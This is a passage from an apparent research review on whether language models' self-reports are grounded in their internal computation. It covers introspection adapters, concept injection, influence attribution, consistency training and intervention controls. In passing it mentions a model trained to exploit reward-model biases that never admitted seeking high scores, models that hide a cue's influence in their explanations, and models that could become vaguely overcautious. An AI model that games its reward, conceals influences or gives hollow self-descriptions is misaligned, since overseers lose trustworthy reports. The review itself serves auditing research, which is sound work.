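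The false reports look much more like a script, because a model that has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training tends to claim some of them anyway. One model had earlier been trained to exploit the biases of a system that scores its answers. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores.

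Kutsyk and Zieliński found that an introspection adapter can succeed completely on one behaviour and fail completely on a similar one. It got correct reports from a version of Qwen3-14B that inserted French phrases into English replies, but none from a version that switched entirely to French in response to a hidden marker. Almost every reply from the second version confidently described some other behaviour.

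One method trains a model to describe a behaviour it learned in fine-tuning without teaching it any descriptions of that behaviour. Researchers record the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and subtract its activations on ordinary prompts. The resulting direction should represent what the model learned. They then train an adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" A penalty stops the model from performing the behaviour, for instance by answering in French, when it should be describing it.

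To check that the reports weren't just repeating the fine-tuning data, the researchers applied the method to copies of the model saved at five points while it was learning to switch to French. Before it switched reliably, at most 8 percent of the questions produced a correct report. Afterwards, more than half did. If the model had been repeating the data, correct reports would probably have appeared earlier.

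This is some of the best evidence that a trained report can depend on what a model has learned to do, although it covers only one behaviour, and a question counts as a success if any of five replies is right. It doesn't show that the model would draw on its own state without help, because the researchers found the relevant direction and trained the model to keep it active before the model described it.

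### What a balanced accuracy of 0.86 means

Zhou and colleagues define influence by how a model's answers change when they remove a piece of information. Suppose a user suggests an answer. If the model doesn't give that answer, they count the suggestion as not influential. If it does, they run the model four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model gives the same answer at most once, and as not influential if it gives it at least three times. They leave out cases where it gives the answer twice.

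Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model credits the user's suggestions that influenced it and how often it correctly doesn't credit those that didn't. A model that always credits the user, or never does, scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, while the same training with shuffled labels left it at 0.50, so the improvement depended on correct labels.

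The figure of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because simply crediting the suggestion whenever the model's answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. This rule works because models rarely give a wrong answer that a user suggested unless the suggestion influenced them. Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored separately the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule is useless. On those answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, which is a better measure of what it learned.

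The model may have learned to judge whether it would have known the answer anyway. It could base that judgment on its internal state, but also on how hard the question looks or on the reasoning it has just written out, both of which another model could use too. Zhou and colleagues did not train a second model to make the same judgments. They say their evidence concerns accuracy, not introspection, and that showing introspection would require cases where nobody could predict a piece of information's influence from the information itself.

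In some cases the model had clearly learned a stock phrase. After training on user suggestions alone, it cited either "your suggested answer" or no source, and its balanced accuracy for answers taken from a software tool fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information fixed this and also improved balanced accuracy on some kinds not included in the training, such as data attached to the question (from 0.51 to 0.75). But for notes in the system prompt, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

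A related method trains models to acknowledge suggestions in their written reasoning. In the same experiments, it raised balanced accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the final answers, which are what users see. A model that learns to mention an influence in one place doesn't necessarily mention it in another.

### Training for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general approach. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for describing itself in one way and behaving in another. They would add a term for consistency, so that training maximises:

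*L*(*θ*) + *λ* E[*φ*]

*L* is the usual measure of performance for a model with weights *θ*. The function *φ* compares several of the model's outputs, and is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. For example, it might compare the statement "I would refuse this request" with what the model does when it receives the request. E is the average over many outputs, and *λ* sets how much consistency counts.

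This would help with the problem in *Strangers to Themselves* that a fixed record of behaviour goes out of date as training changes the model. Instead of relying on a fixed record, *φ* compares each description with the model's current behaviour, which developers can keep measuring.

A model can also become consistent by changing its behaviour to fit its description. Pres and colleagues consider both directions useful, and they are for someone who mainly wants a predictable model. A model that describes itself as carrying the 1 could become consistent by learning to carry. Its report would then be accurate, but it wouldn't show how the original model added. Gemma-4-31B's shift towards typical behaviour is a mild form of this change, because a generic self-description fits a more typical model better.

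A model can also be consistent by being vague. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, and would combine the new term with rewards for being helpful and specific. Without such rewards, the self-report "I processed the numbers and found their sum" would score perfectly, because it is consistent with any method of addition.

The proposal also depends on transfer. Pres and colleagues hope that training on some kinds of consistency will carry over to others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones. The evidence so far is not encouraging. The fine-tuning in *Strangers to Themselves* brought no broad gains, and training on user suggestions alone made reports about other influences worse. More varied training helps, but it helps less the more the test differs from the training. When Shenoy and colleagues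 trained on seven categories of behaviour instead of one, correct reports on new behaviours from those categories rose from 20.5 to 64.4 percent. On AuditBench, correct reports rose from 1.9 to 10.0 percent with five categories and then levelled off. None of these experiments trained a model on a wide range of consistency relations at once, so the hope is still untested.

### Telling access from a script

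A script works only as long as new cases resemble the ones it came from, so a test should use kinds of task that were left out of training. Plunkett and colleagues tested their models on new characters, but the task was still to report five weights. A script would be less useful to a model that was trained to report weights and then asked to describe how it combines numbers from two tables. A model that failed this test might still have access to some of its internal states, since access to one kind need not extend to another. A model could also pass without such access by applying a good general theory of AI models.

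Researchers can guard against guesses based on common sense by using rules that defy it, such as random preference weights. The near-zero correlations for the original models confirm that those models couldn't guess the weights. In a stricter test, researchers give two copies of a model opposite rules for the same task, train both in the same way to report other rules, and then ask both the same question about the rule for that task. An answer that doesn't depend on which copy gives it can be right for at most one of them, so such answers can't be right more than half the time on average. The researchers also have to keep the names of the two rules out of the training text.

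Training a second model on the same correct reports shows how much a model can learn from the reports alone. Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues mostly used second models that differed from the first in other ways too, including the format of their activations. A copy of the first model with a different implanted rule would be a fairer comparison. If copy A follows one rule and copy B another, the researcher can train both on the same correct reports about A, then ask both about parts of A's behaviour that the reports didn't cover. If A answered more accurately, its advantage would have to come from following the rule, because the copies are otherwise alike. But B may start to follow A's rule after training on so many reports about it, just as models answer in German after training on descriptions of Pangolin doing so. The researcher therefore has to check what both copies compute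 before and after the training.

A model could pass all these tests without reading its own computation if learning the rule also gave it a separate tendency to name the rule. The only way to distinguish these two explanations is to change how the model carries out the rule without changing that tendency.

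## Testing whether a report depends on the computation it describes

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether changing a model's internal computation also changes its reports, mostly by altering its activations while it answers questions about itself. They disagree about which results count as introspection.

### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state, including accuracy, grounding and internality. Internality requires that the state influence the description through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from its own sentences doesn't meet this criterion.

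The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. Its answer is accurate, but it didn't represent its own state before it said the word. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought, because stimulation that makes a model say "love" wouldn't by itself lead it to answer yes. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

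Comsa and Shanahan require less, counting as introspection any accurate description of an internal state that the state helped to cause. This includes a model's correct guess at its sampling temperature. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly say that they have a fever, but they haven't introspected.

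Song and colleagues say a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This definition is practical because a self-report is most useful when it tells people something they couldn't find out as easily themselves. Oddly, though, if someone invented an equally reliable probe for the same state that used no more computation, the model would no longer count as introspecting, even though nothing inside it had changed.

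In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but argue that it isn't sufficient. A model that classifies a film review as positive also uses its own activations, but nobody calls that introspection. They also require a second-order process, a computation that takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. Because behaviour alone can't establish that such a process exists, researchers would have to disrupt it while leaving the original task intact, so that the model still answered correctly but expressed the wrong degree of confidence.

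Suppose a model correctly reported that it had used a rough total near 92 to add 36 and 59. The table shows when such a report would count as introspection.

| Definition | The report counts if |
|---|---|
| Comsa and Shanahan | The rough total helped to cause the report |
| Lindsey | It did so inside the model, which registered the estimate as part of its own processing before describing it |
| Song and colleagues | No outsider could discover the rough total as reliably with the same computation or less |
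| Singh and colleagues | A separate process monitored the addition, and researchers could disrupt it without disturbing the sum |

Someone who only wants to know whether a model carried the 1 can ignore much of this dispute. A report that reliably changed with whether the model carried the 1 would be useful even if the model produced it by the same kind of computation it uses to classify film reviews.

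### Injecting a concept

In the main experiment, Lindsey adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and tests whether the model detects it. To get the vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey records the model's activations just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference should mostly represent bread.

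The model then reads a prompt explaining that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network. The prompt asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before that question until the end of the reply, Lindsey changes the activations at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the model's normal activation, *v* is the concept vector and *α* is the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so the text contains no information about which kind of trial it is.

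With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. To succeed, it had to say that it detected a thought before writing the injected word, and name the right concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse.

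The model often failed to notice weak injections, and strong ones dominated its reply. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even in successful trials, Lindsey treats only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. The model's remarks about how the thought felt may be confabulated.

To check whether the injection simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes any more often.

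An intervention can make a report accurate without making it depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For instance, fine-tuning that makes a model take risks may separately make it call itself risky. Morris and Plunkett argue that concept injection largely avoids this problem when the model only has to notice an injection, because a vector for bread doesn't represent the idea of being injected. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, since the vector makes the model likely to mention bread whether or not it notices the injection.

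A commenter on their post pointed out that even the "yes" could be a bypass. If the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, claiming to detect a thought gives it an opening to do so. Lindsey responded by changing the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention bread either way, and it still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials. A tougher test suggested in the same discussion would tell the model that any injected thought will be about some other concept, so that steering it towards bread would favor a "no".

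### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, scoring detection and identification separately. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported detecting an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies, and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent. Neither model named the right concept more than 13.9 percent of the time at any layer.

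The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Qwen's other wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Other results suggest that the models detect an injection and identify the injected concept by different means. When the researchers ended the injection with the prompt instead of continuing it into the reply, Qwen detected it almost as often, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in middle and late layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model notices something unusual, guesses a common word, and gets the right one mainly when continued steering pushes it toward that word.

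Even the detection rates need careful interpretation. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, it agreed in 29 percent of its replies that it felt as though it had hands. The researchers still find a real effect, because at the better layers Qwen said yes more often to the detection question than to any of these control questions.

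Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In some trials, they left the activations alone and instead put sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B often called these trials injections too. When a third option for manipulated prompts was added, it performed near chance. This suggests that the model responds to anything odd. But a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, and the researchers concede that some prompts probably produce much the same activations as an injection. No model could tell such a prompt from an injection by examining itself, so failing this test doesn't rule out introspection.

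Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that noticing an internal change is introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. They injected a vector at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open models were right in 44 to 66 percent of trials with an injection, but these trials used only concepts selected because the models had located them well in earlier trials.

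They then found 32 attention heads ("gate heads") that affected whether a model reported any change, and one or two ("router heads") that affected which position it named. When they restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. When they replaced the router heads' outputs with those from a run with the injection at a different position, the model usually named that position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had earlier traced a similar arrangement, in which injected concepts activate features that suppress a default "No". In both cases, the model's report depends on identifiable internal components, which is much better evidence of grounding than an accuracy score.

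However, the location of an injection may be unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences. Even when the network's weights were still random, a linear probe could find the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. Early in pretraining, the probe reached 98.3 percent while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were 89.6 percent correct. It had learned to report information that was already easy to extract from its internal state, which doesn't necessarily help it report how it computes anything.

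Information can also be available to a model and affect its behaviour without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed models' behaviour and was still decodable where they formed their answers. Yet however they were asked, the models reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. The model could learn to name the state without error, so the lack of reports wasn't due to an inability to report it.

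### From injected thoughts to methods

These experiments are weaker evidence about arithmetic than they might seem. Nothing unusual happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59, so a mechanism that detects when something is out of place would not be triggered. Even if it were, it wouldn't distinguish an estimate from a carry. An explanation of a method consists almost entirely of the kind of detail that Qwen and Llama rarely got right.

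"I carried the 1" may be like "apple", the most likely thing to say when a model has no better information, but only by analogy. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusions to injections and expect that other mechanisms may matter elsewhere, such as in reports of preferences.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an explanation after the fact. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a grounded account of how it did an addition would also have to. But checking whether a word fits an earlier state is much easier than describing the steps that led to an answer.

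### A learned rule that becomes reportable

Implanting preferences in a model allows a closer test. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen3-32B only on the choices of 100 fictional characters with random preference weights, then asked it about those weights in separate conversations.

| Copy of the model | Intended weights compared with those it used | Weights it used compared with those it reported |
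|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The numbers are correlations. Between the two checkpoints, the model's reports improved far more than its choices, which improved only a little. The researchers had chosen the training settings partly by how accurate the reports were, so the result shows that accurate reports can emerge, but not that they usually do. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make the choices but not to report the weights, and two of them gave reports that correlated negatively with their behaviour.

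To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights from one layer after another, starting from either end of the network. The later copy's choices and reports responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the first copy's. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for the layers that produce words to use it.

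They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and had failed to report its preferences accurately when all 40 were trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only later layers left its accuracy scores near zero or negative, so the improvement didn't come just from training fewer weights. In other experiments, a model that can't state a rule it has learned, such as the subtraction in the task with Greek letters, may likewise have stored the rule in the wrong place for reporting it.

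The researchers then asked whether they could tell which models reported accurately without reading the reports. They froze the copies from checkpoints 1000 and 3000 and gave each a small adapter trained on the choices of one new character, which produced 32 matched pairs. Both models in a pair made good choices, with correlations of at least 0.9, but only the one built on the later copy reported its preferences well.

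For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to the numbers in its reports. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** lists the contributions to choices and **b** the contributions to reports. Suppose an adapter has three parts that contribute 3, 1 and 0 to its choices. If they contribute 2, 2 and 0 to its reports, the similarity is 8 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.89. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.10.

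The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. The contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. The contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and gave the model the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. They had evidently learned something they used for both choosing and reporting.

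### How much the similarity test can show

The two groups also differ in how long their frozen copies had trained. More training might increase both similarity and report accuracy without one causing the other. Comparing characters within the early copy avoids this problem, but the correlation between similarity and report accuracy in that comparison was only 0.20, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

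The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a model with accurate reports but a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through a process unconnected with its choices.

The setting is also narrow. The preferences are linear and have five parts, and the researchers studied small adapters, not whole models. Gemma-4-31B also learned to report its preferences accurately, and the trained weights again mattered in early layers, but it didn't show the same delay between learning to choose and learning to report. The researchers did not repeat the similarity test on Gemma.

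Another limit is that the model chooses in one conversation and reports in another, so its report can't be about a particular choice. The choices and reports both seem to draw on the same stored preferences. If someone made the model ignore ceiling height in just one decision, these results give no reason to expect a later report to reflect that change. To test a claim about a particular sum, such as "I carried the 1," researchers would have to intervene on the model's computation of that sum.

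### One control for every claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for such interventions. Whoever claims that an explanation uses a certain variable has to show that changing this variable affects the explanation more than a similar change that carries no information about it:

specificity = Δ(*I*<sub>C</sub>) − Δ(*I*<sub>0</sub>)

Δ is the effect on the explanation, *I*<sub>C</sub> is an intervention on the variable C, and *I*<sub>0</sub> is the matched control.

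The study used multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which an expert supposedly endorses a wrong answer. With this cue, the three main models, all small and open, chose the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. They rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers, but a model could use the cue without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for the cue's influence on the computation behind the explanation, using three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept.

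| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | The same number of random components of the same kind | The selected components did 1.85 times as well, short of the required 2 |
| Activations copied from answering to explaining shift the explanation | Activations from a run in which the expert endorsed another option | The shifts were almost equal, 0.194 and 0.189 |
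| Erasing a direction that identifies the cued option shifts the explanation | A direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the options | In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect |

In the last result, the direction identified the cued option almost perfectly, and erasing it had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction of similar shape. Only the scrambled control showed that most of this effect was unrelated to which option the expert endorsed. The whole effect was also only about 0.3 percent as large as the effect of changing the cue itself.

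A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but the intervention on the cue changed its activations about 3 to 12 times as much as the controls did. Eftekharizadeh therefore recommends measuring the size of each change, because directions of equal length can change activations by very different amounts.

A failed test doesn't rule out a link, because the explanation might use the cue in another layer or another form. These tests used the layer where the cue was easiest to read, often close to the input, which isn't necessarily the layer the explanation would depend on. Eftekharizadeh also acknowledges a flaw in the design. The answer in the text stayed fixed while the expert's opinion changed, so the expert agreed with the answer in one condition and contradicted it in the other.

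### Testing "I carried the 1"

No published experiment applies this standard to an explanation of arithmetic, but the components needed for one exist. The best model to start with is one that has been shown to carry when it adds, such as Gemma-7B, which has two attention heads that supply the carry in sums like 44+28. The researcher would need a version of the model that can answer questions about itself, and would have to confirm that the two heads also supply the carry in that version.

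When the model chooses the tens digit, the researcher replaces the outputs of these heads with their outputs from 44+25, which has the same tens digits but no carry. If the replacement removes only the carry, the model should answer 62 instead of 72. If it gives any other answer, the replacement didn't remove only the carry, and we can't learn anything from the report.

The researcher then asks the model whether the ones column passed a 1 to the tens column. To test whether the model bases its report only on the visible answer, the researcher writes the answer into the text, trying both 72 and 62 with the carry and both without it. The changed activations stay in place so that the model can still use them, and the model processes everything after the answer normally.

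| Carry inside the model | Answer in the text | Grounded report | Report inferred from the answer | Recited report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 72 | Carried | Carried | Carried |
| Removed | 72 | Didn't carry | Carried | Carried |
| Present | 62 | Carried | Didn't carry | Carried |
| Removed | 62 | Didn't carry | Didn't carry | Carried |

The informative cases are those where the text suggests a different computation from the one the model used. If the conversation shows 72 and the model reports that it didn't carry, the report would contain something that no reader could know from the conversation.

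The report might also change because of the tampering itself. As a control, the researcher can use the heads' outputs from 44+26, which has slightly different digits but still produces a carry. The answer should stay at 72, and the model should still report that it carried. Suppose the probability of that report falls from 0.95 to 0.60 with the outputs from 44+25, and to 0.65 with those from 44+26. Only 0.05 of the 0.35 drop would be specific to the carry. The researcher should check that both replacements change the activations by similar amounts, and run the test in reverse by adding a carry to 44+25. That should change the answer from 69 to 79 and the report from not having carried to having carried.

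Measuring these probabilities is better than relying only on the wording of replies. In Eftekharizadeh's study, the interventions left nearly all the written explanations unchanged, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Open questions such as "How did you get that?" are still worth asking because users ask them.

If the report doesn't change, it may still be grounded in a way the test can't detect. The model reads 44+28 again while it explains, and could use the same heads to work out the carry a second time. It would then be describing this second computation rather than the one that produced the answer. Training might help a model use the right information. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which models' accurate reports of an internal signal relied on other signals that usually accompanied it. In that work, training on interventions reduced this reliance.

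Claude 3.5 Haiku needs a different test because the traces of 36+59 show no carry to remove. A researcher could replace the component for 6 plus 9 with the one for 1 plus 2, confirm that the model would now answer 93, write 95 into the text instead, and prompt the model for an explanation. If the explanation still described adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1, it would not depend on the component that had supplied the last digit. If a later model's explanation described estimating the total, the researcher could change the rough estimate from about 92 to about 72. The model's answer should become 75, and a grounded report should mention a total near 72 even if the researcher writes 95 into the text.

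Researchers could run the same test on models trained on rewritten procedure text. One group might be trained on text in which pupils "carry the 1" and another on text in which they "pass on a ten". If each group used the phrase from its training text, but only when the carry was present, the training text would determine the wording and the computation would determine whether the phrase appeared.
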